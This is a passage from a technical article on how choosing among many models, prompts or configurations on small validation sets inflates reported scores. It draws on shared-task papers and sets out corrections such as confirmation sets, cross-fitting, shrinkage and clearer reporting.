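That average is close to what selection alone would produce. Suppose a team chooses among eight candidates that each have about 80% accuracy on 160 posts and share 70% of their error variance. The selection formula gives an optimism of 2.5 points if the candidates are equally good, and 1.6 points if their true accuracies have a standard deviation of two points. The five largest drops are harder to interpret individually. Each is 1.4 to 2.1 standard errors from zero and closer to the expected drop of about two points, and these five are the worst of 22 results.

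Kianimoghadam Jouneghani offers more specific explanations. In Hindi, Persian and Urdu, the systems labelled 67% to 83% of posts as polarised, which the paper considers excessive. In Italian and Punjabi, the paper suggests that the models had adapted to the wording of the development posts. These explanations may be right, but gaps of this size can arise without them. The same caution applies to Telugu, Burmese and Polish, where the paper credits the gains to robust models, because all three gains are about one standard error or less.

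The paper calls the German result a trap. A model specialised in German beat the multilingual one by 7.0 points on the development set, then finished 5.1 points behind the best entry on the test set. But its own score fell by only 3.0 points, and the 5.1-point gap also depends on how good the other team's system is. Knowing whether the 7.0-point advantage was real would require the multilingual model's test score, which the paper doesn't give.

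### The Khmer rise

Khmer had the largest gain, but Kianimoghadam Jouneghani treats the result as a failure. About 90.8% of the Khmer test posts are polarised, and the system labelled 95.6% of the posts polarised. The published scores imply that it recognised only about 94 of the 275 neutral posts. Its accuracy was 92.7%, about two points better than calling every post polarised.

Macro-F1 gives the neutral label half the weight, so the score depends on few posts. If the development set has the same mix of labels, only about 31 of its 332 posts are neutral, and the system would recognise ten or eleven of them. Recognising one more would raise macro-F1 by about 1.7 points, so two or three posts could account for the whole rise. Logging the F1 of each label, or comparing label frequencies as the Nürnberg team did, would reveal this problem.

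### Label quality and changes after selection

Label errors lower a score, but they create a gap only if one set has more of them than the other. Suppose a system answers 85% of the items correctly on a task with two labels. If 5% of the labels are wrong at random, its measured accuracy is 81.5%. If 15% are wrong, it is 74.5%. A team that develops on the cleaner labels and is tested on the noisier ones would see a drop of seven points, although the system is equally good on both.

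The Task 9 results fit this. Naseem and colleagues measured how much annotators agreed in each language, mostly on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Burmese had one of the lowest values, 0.13, yet its score rose from development to test. Persian had a value of 0.78, and its score fell by 6.6 points. Poor agreement probably makes a language harder in both sets, but the organisers give only one value per language, which can't show whether the labels were worse in one set.

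Kianimoghadam Jouneghani's test scores also come from different models than the development scores. After choosing a configuration, the author retrained it on the training and development posts together, with one fixed seed. The development posts added only about 5% more data in most languages, so any gain from them was probably small. But results also vary between training runs, and the paper doesn't measure by how much. A team can measure the effect of retraining by keeping the original model and scoring both models on the test set once the labels are available.

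The Task 9 organisers did release the test labels afterwards, which made such comparisons possible for another entry. Guo and Chang (2026), in *YEZE at SemEval-2026 Task 9*, averaged the probabilities of two multilingual models, giving one a weight of 0.7 in every language. They chose that weight on the development data. On the test set, the ensemble averaged 79.6, compared with 78.8 and 77.8 for the two models alone. In Italian, however, the more heavily weighted model scored 52.5 and the other 66.2, so the ensemble scored 59.1.

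Their average of 79.6 is the same as Kianimoghadam Jouneghani's, which came from choosing a separate system for each language. The two entries used different models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of choosing systems this way. It is still a reason to doubt that 160 posts per language are enough for separate choices to improve scores.

### Checks that need no test labels

A team can run several checks using only its stored predictions. The first is to rank all the candidates on each half of the development set, as the Nürnberg team did for ChildSafeAds. A low correlation between the two rankings means that the set is too small to order these candidates reliably or that they are about equally good.

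The same halves give a rough estimate of the optimism. The team picks the winner on one half, notes how far its score drops on the other, and repeats this with many random splits. Each score's error is √2 times larger on half the data, so if the candidates are equally good, the optimism on the full set is about 70% of the average drop. An average drop of four points suggests 2.8 points of optimism. This check can't detect a difference between the development and test data, because both halves come from the development set.

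The team can look for such a difference by scoring its system separately by source, language or topic. Suppose it gets 85% of news sentences right and 65% of forum posts. If news makes up 80% of the development set, the overall score is 81%. If the test set is half news and half forum posts, the expected score is 75%, six points lower, even though accuracy on each source is unchanged. Where the rules allow it, the team can usually count the sources or languages in the test inputs without seeing any labels, then recalculate its development score using the test set's proportions.

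This works only for sources that appear in the development set. For a new source, the nearest substitute is to leave one known source out of the training data and measure how much the score on that source falls.

### A test score higher than the validation score

SHROOM-Visions, a 2026 competition on detecting hallucinations, had a test set with such a new source. Teams received an image, a question and a model's answer in English, French, Italian or Chinese, and had to mark the characters in the answer that the image does not support. One of the scores, computed for each answer, is the correlation between the probability a system gives each character and the share of annotators who marked it. If the annotators marked nothing, the system gets 1 if it also marks nothing and 0 otherwise.

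Schwartz (2026), in *Team eye-be-am at SHROOM-Visions*, held out 1,533 answers, a tenth of the released training data, for validation. One part of the system was a model with about 400 billion parameters that followed written instructions without fine-tuning. Its average score was 0.287 on the validation data and 0.355 on the hidden test set. A small model that Schwartz fine-tuned scored about the same on both, 0.457 and 0.454.

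The difference affected a design decision. On the validation data, adding the large model to the best small one raised the score by only 0.003, so a team going by that result might have dropped the large model. On the test set, the same addition raised the score by 0.031.

Schwartz thinks the most likely cause is label quality. The validation answers came from the training data and shared its labelling errors, while the organisers prepared the test set separately. A large model that marks the right characters would lose points on the validation data whenever an annotator was wrong. There is evidence that the training labels are inconsistent. Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues (2026), in *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions*, found that 80% to 86% of the characters labelled as hallucinated had been marked by only one of three annotators.

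The organisers' paper, *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026), suggests another cause. About two-thirds of the test answers came from the same models and sampling methods as the training data. The other third, 400 per language, were answers in which people had deliberately written errors, and the training data had none of these. The organisers published each team's scores by source, so the average over the four languages can be recalculated without this third.

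| Entry | Team's own held-out data | Whole test set | Test set without human-written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz | 0.470 | 0.490 | 0.459 |
| Ehsan and colleagues | 0.505 | 0.573 | 0.526 |

Without the human-written answers, Schwartz's entry did slightly worse on the test set than on the validation data, and the rise in Ehsan and colleagues' score shrank from 0.068 to 0.021. These answers therefore explain most of the rise in both entries' scores. The comparison is approximate for Schwartz, whose submitted system differed somewhat from the one scored on the validation data.

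These figures are for whole entries, and no breakdown by source is available for the large model alone. If the model scored 0.287 on the ordinary test answers, as it did on the validation data, it would have needed about 0.50 on the human-written ones to average 0.355. That is plausible, since Schwartz's full entry scored about 0.55 on those answers.

The human-written answers also lowered the score a system gets by marking nothing. Schwartz observed that such a system would score about 0.287 on the validation data, where many answers have no marked errors. On the test set it averages only 0.185, because almost every human-written answer contains an error. The large model scored 0.17 above that, more than twice the 0.07 margin that Schwartz calculated from the validation figure.

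Label quality may still have contributed. Vázquez and colleagues cite earlier work in which annotators agreed more often on the human-written errors, so the new source probably had cleaner labels. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to relabel a sample of the validation answers more carefully and score the large model on the new labels.

### What hidden test labels leave unresolved

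If the labels stay secret, each upload gives the team only a total score, or a few scores by subtask or language. From these, the team can't tell whether a lower test score came from an unlucky draw of test examples, harder examples or worse labels. It also can't separate the effects of changes it made together. In one upload, Schwartz gave the small model text that other software had read from the images and also added the validation examples to its training data. Schwartz acknowledges that the test score can't distinguish the two effects. Submitting the system with only one of the changes would have helped, but it would have used another upload.

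Organisers can help most by releasing the test labels after the competition. If they want to reuse the test set, they can instead publish one baseline's development and test scores. Nobody selects a fixed baseline by its development score, so every team can see from the gap between its two scores how much the sets themselves differ, apart from noise. Naseem and colleagues published a baseline's test scores for all 22 languages but not its development scores.

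Organisers can also publish scores by source, as Vázquez and colleagues did, and by label, and they can report annotator agreement separately for each set. Explaining how they divided the data would also help, because a random split is unlikely to produce sets that really differ, while a split by date or event is more likely to.

Published margins of error can also be misleading. Vázquez and colleagues calculated theirs by resampling the test set. In English, the baseline that marks nothing scored 0.155, with a 95% interval from 0.03 to 0.30. Because that baseline scores either 0 or 1 on each answer, the standard formula for a proportion applies, and for 1,201 answers it gives an interval from about 0.13 to 0.18. The published interval is several times too wide, perhaps because each resample contained far fewer answers than the test set. A team that relied on it could mistake a real gap between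 development and test scores for noise.

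## Estimating and reporting a score after selection

The winning system's validation score is usually higher than its accuracy on new examples. To report a better estimate, a team can score the winner on labelled examples that had no influence on the choice, but this uses up labels. Alternatively, it can estimate how much of the winning score is due to luck and subtract that amount, which needs no extra labels but relies on assumptions about the candidates.

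### Holding back a confirmation set

A confirmation set is a group of labelled examples that the team sets aside before it trains anything:

1. Divide the labelled examples into a selection part and a confirmation part, keeping related examples together.
2. Train, compare, combine and tune using only the selection part and the training data.
3. Fix the final system.
4. Score it once on the confirmation part and report the result, whatever it is.

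If the team goes back to step 2 because of a disappointing result, the confirmation set becomes a second validation set. Even choosing between two finalists on it inflates the winner's score a little. If two equally good models share 70% of their error variance, the higher-scoring one on 100 examples scores about 1.2 points too high on average.

Suppose a team has 400 labelled items besides its training data. Its 20 candidates have an average true accuracy of 80%, with a true spread of one point, and share 70% of their error variance. The team can select on all 400 items, or select on 300 and confirm on 100. The selection formula gives the averages below. The typical error is the root-mean-square error, which includes both the optimism and the random error.

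| | All 400 for selection | 300 for selection, 100 for confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy of the chosen candidate | 81.3 | 81.2 |
| Its score on the selection items | 82.8 | 83.0 |
| Score the team reports | 82.8 | 81.2 |
| Typical error of the reported score (points) | 2.4 | 3.9 |

Setting aside 100 items for confirmation lowers true accuracy by only about 0.1 points. The confirmation score is right on average, but it is typically further from the true accuracy than the inflated score is. Its 95% margin is ±7.7 points, which is too wide to correct an inflation of a point or two.

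The confirmation set is more useful when optimism is large. In this example, it gives the more accurate figure once optimism exceeds about 3.4 points, and searches over ensembles can produce much more, as the six extra points in the persona study suggest. It also reveals mistakes that no formula covers, such as validation examples that leaked into the training data. Its errors average out across many papers, whereas optimism always inflates the scores.

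A small confirmation set gives an unreliable macro-F1 because rare classes count as much as common ones. A hundred ChildSafeAds examples would contain only about one case of unhealthy food marketing. Small improvements are also hard to confirm. If one of the system and a baseline is right and the other wrong on 10% of the examples, it takes about 960 examples to reduce the margin of error on the difference to two percentage points.

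### Nested cross-validation

A team can avoid giving up any labels for good if it has enough computing time. In nested cross-validation, it repeats the entire search on different parts of the data:

1. Divide the examples into five outer folds.
2. Leave out one fold and run the whole search on the other four, with its own cross-validation inside them.
3. Score the winner of that search on the fold left out.
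4. Do the same for each of the other folds and average the five scores.
5. Run the search once more on all the examples to get the final system.

With 20 configurations and five inner folds, one search takes 100 training runs, so five outer folds add about 500. The result estimates the accuracy of the search procedure, not of one model, because the five searches may pick different configurations. It will be slightly low for the final system, which trains on more data. Every choice that uses labels has to happen inside the loop, including thresholds, checkpoints and ensemble members. If the team tuned a prompt on all the examples beforehand, the score is still inflated.

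If the candidates are already trained on separate data, the outer loop needs no new training. In a procedure known as cross-fitting, the team picks the best candidate on four folds, scores it on the fifth with the stored predictions, and repeats this until each fold has been used for scoring once. In the example with 400 items, each choice would use 320, which would lower true accuracy by less than 0.1 points compared with using all 400. The average of the five scores would have a random error of roughly two points, about half that of the confirmation set.

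This looks like the best option for the 400-item team, but it only works if the pool of candidates doesn't depend on those 400 items, and many teams won't meet that condition. If the team used the items' labels to decide which learning rates to try next or which checkpoint to keep from each run, the candidates' scores already benefit from luck on those items, and rotating the folds can't remove it.

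### Repeated splitting of a frozen shortlist

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a related method called SIREN for prompts and programs that an automatic search has tuned. It starts once the search is over:

1. Freeze a shortlist of the candidates that the search kept.
2. Take a pool of labelled items that the search never used and split it at random into halves.
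3. Turn the candidates' scores on one half into weights, with more weight for higher scores.
4. Average the candidates' scores on the other half using those weights.
5. Repeat with other random splits (ten in their experiments) and average the results.

This approach requires a second pool of labelled data. Their searches used 100 items, and the pools for reporting had 1,101 law questions and 1,251 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro. In simulations with ten candidates, the 95% interval was about ±6.5 points with 100 items, ±4.4 with 200 and ±2.8 with 500.

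The weights are meant to make the interval reliable. When two candidates are nearly tied, a rule that always picks the higher score can switch its choice when a few items change, and the usual interval does not account for this. In simulated near-ties, 95% intervals for that rule contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time, compared with at least 93.7% for the weighted rule.

However, the weights in the main experiments are almost equal. A candidate that gets 35% of the questions right has only 1.05 times the weight of one that gets 30%. The method therefore estimates something close to the average accuracy of the shortlist, but a team would submit the best candidate. In the main comparisons, the ordinary winner's score was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above SIREN's reference value, and much of that gap is probably the real difference in accuracy between the best candidate and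 the average one.

Zhang and colleagues recognise the problem and also compare each method with the accuracy of its own rule. In this comparison, the winner's score was 0.22 points too high on average and SIREN's estimate was 0.05 points too low, but their average absolute errors were nearly the same. The comparison treats the candidates' observed scores as their true accuracies, so it can't detect luck in those scores.

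A simulation with known accuracies gives clearer evidence. It used 500 items and equally accurate candidates. The best score was 1.5 points too high with three candidates and 4.0 points too high with 50, while SIREN's estimate stayed within 0.4 points of the truth. When one system had 50 candidates and an equally good rival had three, the system with 50 got the higher score 94% of the time.

They also compared SIREN with nested cross-validation, rerunning the complete search 20 times for one model on the law questions. Nested cross-validation gave 32.4% for the winners. SIREN gave 32.7%, against 32.0% for the same weighted rule on the outer test items. The figures are close but come from a single configuration. SIREN needs only one search, so its interval can't include the variation between searches. For a team that wants a figure for one submitted model, cross-fitting is a better choice,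 as is SIREN with much more weight on the top scorer.

### Subtracting the luck

The remaining corrections need no extra labels. Shrinkage keeps only the part of the winner's lead that is probably real:

1. Leave out failed runs and calculate the average and variance of the validation scores.
2. Estimate the variance of the true accuracies, as described earlier, by subtracting the individual error variance from the variance of the scores. Use zero if the result is negative.
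3. Divide the variance of the true accuracies by the variance of the scores. This is the real share of the lead.
4. Multiply the winner's lead over the average by this share and add the result to the average.

For the team that selects on all 400 items, the average score is 80.0 and the winner's is 82.8. Two candidates differ on about 9.6% of the examples, so the error variance specific to each candidate is 1.2 squared points. The scores have a variance of 2.2, which leaves 1.0, or 45%, for differences in true accuracy. The winner's corrected score is therefore 80.0 + 0.45 × 2.8 = 81.3.

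With only 20 scores, the variance is a rough estimate, and the real share could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. Across that range, the corrected score would move only between 80.6 and 81.6. The shared error is larger, at 1.7 points, and shrinkage can't reduce it. If the formula's assumptions hold, the corrected score would still have a typical error of about two points, making it more accurate than both figures in the table.

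A team can instead estimate the optimism from the effective number of candidates and subtract it from the score. With 70% of the error variance shared, 20 candidates count as about four, and the best of four independent scores on 400 items is on average 2.1 points too high. The true optimism here is 1.5 points, so the corrected score is about half a point too low. The method overcorrects because it assumes that all the candidates are equally good.

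If the team treated all 20 candidates as independent, it would subtract 3.7 points and end up with a score 2.2 points too low. The uncorrected score is only 1.5 points too high, so this correction would increase the error. With the common shortcut √(2 ln K), the team would subtract 4.9 points and end up 3.4 points too low.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection*, the August 2026 preprint on pools of prompts, found the same problem in real data. It compares six ways to report the best prompt:

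- the uncorrected score
- a simple split of the validation set
- cross-fitting
- a bootstrap correction, which resamples the examples to estimate the optimism
- an extreme-value correction for the actual number of candidates
- the same correction for the effective number

Correcting for the actual number overshot so far that it was worse than reporting the score unchanged. Correcting for the effective number did better on bias, squared error and the coverage of 90% intervals, and it matched or beat all the other methods on squared error.

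That result may favour the effective number somewhat. One of the preprint's two estimates of it relies on the winner's true accuracy, which a team normally can't observe. If the correction used that estimate, it used information that wasn't available to the other methods.

The preprint also supports a simpler method, which is to resample a stored table of right and wrong answers. For an evolutionary prompt search run live on three tasks, this reproduced the observed optimism within a 90% prediction band each time. A team that stores every candidate's answer to every validation example can therefore repeat its own selection thousands of times on resampled data and measure the inflation. The same table can help the team decide how to split a fixed number of model evaluations between more prompts and more examples. On tasks where accuracy was already near its ceiling, nearly all the evaluations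 should go to more examples. On a task with room to improve, trying more prompts continued to help.

### Models that rewrote their own instructions

Hu and Tang tested many of these ideas by using the same examples to guide a long series of choices. A language model followed a written instruction to classify questions by type, sort customers' messages to a bank, or solve grade-school mathematics problems. In each of 20 rounds, the model was given four of its mistakes and wrote four new versions of the instruction. The procedure scored these versions on a fixed set of 16, 64 or 256 selection items and kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. Hu and Tang measured accuracy on 600 held-out items. They wrote down the design and hypotheses before the main runs and used eight random seeds for each setting.

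| Model size and task | Overstatement, 16 items | 64 items | 256 items | Real gain, 16 items | Real gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, question types | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7 billion, question types | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion, bank messages | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5 billion, mathematics | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

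The overstatement is the final instruction's score on the selection items minus its held-out accuracy. It was 13 to 20 points with 16 items and 1 to 5 points with 256. A larger selection set also led to better instructions for question types, but not for the other two tasks. On the bank messages, selection scores in the loops with 16 items rose by 12.5 points while the model got no better at the task.

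The starting instructions were a single sentence, so the first rewrite was often a large, real improvement. Other loops, run with a newer 4-billion-parameter model, began from an instruction that was already good, which is closer to the situation of a fine-tuning team with a working recipe. In the four seeds planned at the outset, the reported gain with 16 items was 12.5 points on question types, where the model had become 2.2 points worse, and 14.1 points on bank messages, where its accuracy had not changed. With 256 items, the reported gains were 5.4 points on question types and 3.3 on bank messages, and the real gains were 4.3 and 1.8.

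The prompt optimiser GEPA also overstated its gains. On the bank messages with 16 validation items, it reported a gain of 18.8 points when the real gain was 1.2. With 256 items, reported and real gains differed by at most three points on every task.

Hu and Tang tried three stricter rules for accepting a new instruction. The first required a significant result on an exact test. The second chose the best version on half of the items and kept it only if it also beat the current instruction on the other half. The third used results from a pilot study to estimate the true gain and accepted the change only if that estimate was positive.

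None of these rules beat keeping the best scorer. With 16 items, the pilot-based rule finished 2.1 points lower on average and the two-halves rule 1.6 lower, though neither difference was clearly larger than noise. The exact test finished 7.4 and 12.3 points lower on question types. With so few items, a new instruction must correct at least five answers to pass that test, or at least seven if it spoils one, so the test accepted only one change in eight full runs with the larger model. With 64 items, the published gains, averaged over the four settings, are 9.3 points for keeping the best scorer, 8.6 for the two-halves rule, 8.1 for the pilot-based rule and 7.7 for the exact test.

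The stricter rules rejected real improvements, and they may have been unnecessary in part because the current instruction's score is already inflated by luck, which makes it hard to replace. A better estimate of what these loops had achieved would therefore have helped more than a better way to choose.

Hu and Tang compared several such estimates of the gain of the final instruction over the starting one. The table gives their typical error in points.

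| Estimate | 16 selection items | 64 selection items | 256 selection items |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loop's own reported gain | 15.5 | 9.0 | 4.7 |
| Reported gain after shrinkage | 10.7 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| Gain on 64 unused items | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| Gain on 128 unused items | 4.4 | 4.9 | 5.1 |

With 16 selection items, scoring on 64 unused items cut the error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. Scoring both instructions on the unused items takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the loop's budget for scoring candidates. The remaining error is still nearly as large as the average true gain of 6.2 points. Shrinkage removed almost all of the average bias, but individual results remained far off because the candidates' shared errors had built up on the reused items.

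With 256 selection items, which is closer to what shared-task teams have, the selection loop's own score was more accurate than the score on 64 unused items. This agrees with the 400-item example. A small confirmation set helps most when the selection set is tiny or the team has reused it heavily.

The candidates in these experiments were written instructions rather than fine-tuned weights. The arithmetic of selection is the same for both, but the effect sizes may differ. Most of the rewritten instructions after the first round made the model worse, while models trained from different seeds of one good recipe usually perform about equally well. Twenty rounds of rewriting also reuse the same examples more than many fine-tuning teams would, although a team that tunes thresholds and ensembles on those examples may come close.

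### Testing a later update on the same examples

An inflated score can help a team that only needs to decide whether to replace its chosen model with a newer version. Suppose the team picked the best of several models on 256 validation examples and then trained it further. It still has the old model's answers, so scoring the new version on the same examples takes 256 evaluations and gives 256 comparisons. On fresh examples, the team would have to run both models, so 256 evaluations would give only 128 comparisons.

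The old model's luck on the reused examples makes its score harder to beat. *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, from November 2026, proves that a particular test remains valid despite this reuse. The team counts the repairs (examples that only the new version gets right) and the regressions (examples that only the old one gets right). It then calculates the probability that a fair coin would give at least that many repairs, and accepts the update if this is 5% or less. If the versions differ on 29 examples, the update needs at least 20 repairs.

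The proof considers only the examples on which the two versions differ. Each is either a repair, which the old model got wrong, or a regression, which it got right. If the update is no better than the old model, each of these examples is at most as likely to be a repair as a regression. Regressions raised the old model's score during selection and repairs lowered it, so knowing that the old model was selected makes regressions more likely and repairs less likely. An update that is no better than the old model therefore passes the test at most 5% of the time, however many mistakes the models share.

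The guarantee has several conditions:

- The examples are independent draws from the same source. Several videos from one channel would break this.
- Each answer is simply right or wrong, and the team selects and tests with the same scoring. The proof doesn't cover macro-F1.
- The old model was the one with the highest accuracy on these examples, with ties broken by a rule fixed in advance.
- The team settled the recipe, the training data and the seed for updating every candidate before it saw any validation scores. It also fixed the number of examples for the test.

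The last condition is the hardest to meet. A team breaks it by picking the update's best checkpoint on the same examples, and the paper includes a case in which choosing the update with those examples makes the guarantee fail. The guarantee also covers only one update, so the risk can build up over a series of updates.

The experiments used fine-tuned weights, unlike those of Hu and Tang. In the main runs, the researchers chose the best of three fine-tuned models on 256 examples, and the winner's score was on average 1.5 to 3.3 points above its test accuracy. Of 56 updates that the researchers deliberately trained badly, the acceptance test accepted one, which happened to improve test accuracy. Reusing examples gave no clear advantage over testing on fresh ones in those runs, with differences in final accuracy of −0.2 and +0.2 points. In 112 earlier runs where every update helped, the test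 that reused examples accepted 88% of updates, compared with 77% for the test on fresh examples.

A team can use the test to decide whether to adopt an update, but the test doesn't provide a score to publish. The old model's score is still too high, and the measured gain can be biased in either direction. In one constructed case, the reused examples make a harmful update look less harmful than it is on average, even though the test remains valid.

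### What a paper should state

A reader can judge a reported score only with some knowledge of the search behind it. An entry or system paper should state:

- how many candidates the team scored, counting every checkpoint, prompt, threshold setting and ensemble
- which labelled data it used to compare them, how many examples these contained and whether it had used them for earlier choices
- the rule for choosing, including how it broke ties and whether it fixed the rule beforehand
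- the final system's score on data that played no part in any choice, with the number of examples and a margin of error

The team that held back 100 examples can report this in three sentences: "We trained 20 models, using four seeds at each of five learning rates, and kept the last checkpoint of each run. We submitted the model that scored highest on 300 development examples, with an accuracy of 83.0%. On 100 examples that we had not used before, it scored 81% (95% interval 73% to 89%)." The report should include the interval so that readers can see how wide it is.

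Listing the other candidates that the data can't rule out as the best is also useful. *The Leaderboard Lottery* (2026) simulated leaderboards with data modelled on a public ranking of open language models, and found that the reported winner was the best model only 0% to 58% of the time. It recommends publishing a set of plausible winners that contains the best model with 95% confidence. The set excludes a model only when there is evidence that another is better. A fine-tuning team could do the same with its 20 candidates, and most of them would probably belong in the set.

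In a shared task, the organisers' test set serves as a confirmation set for a team's first upload, as long as the team knows nothing about the test labels beforehand. The team's paper should report that first score and the number of uploads as well as the best score. Sharing a table that shows which development examples each candidate got right would let other researchers calculate the optimism themselves.

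Teams with no unused data left when they write up their results can still report the selection score, as long as they label it as one. They can also give a shrunken estimate next to it and say that they held back no data, as Zendehdel Nobari and Sooratgar did.
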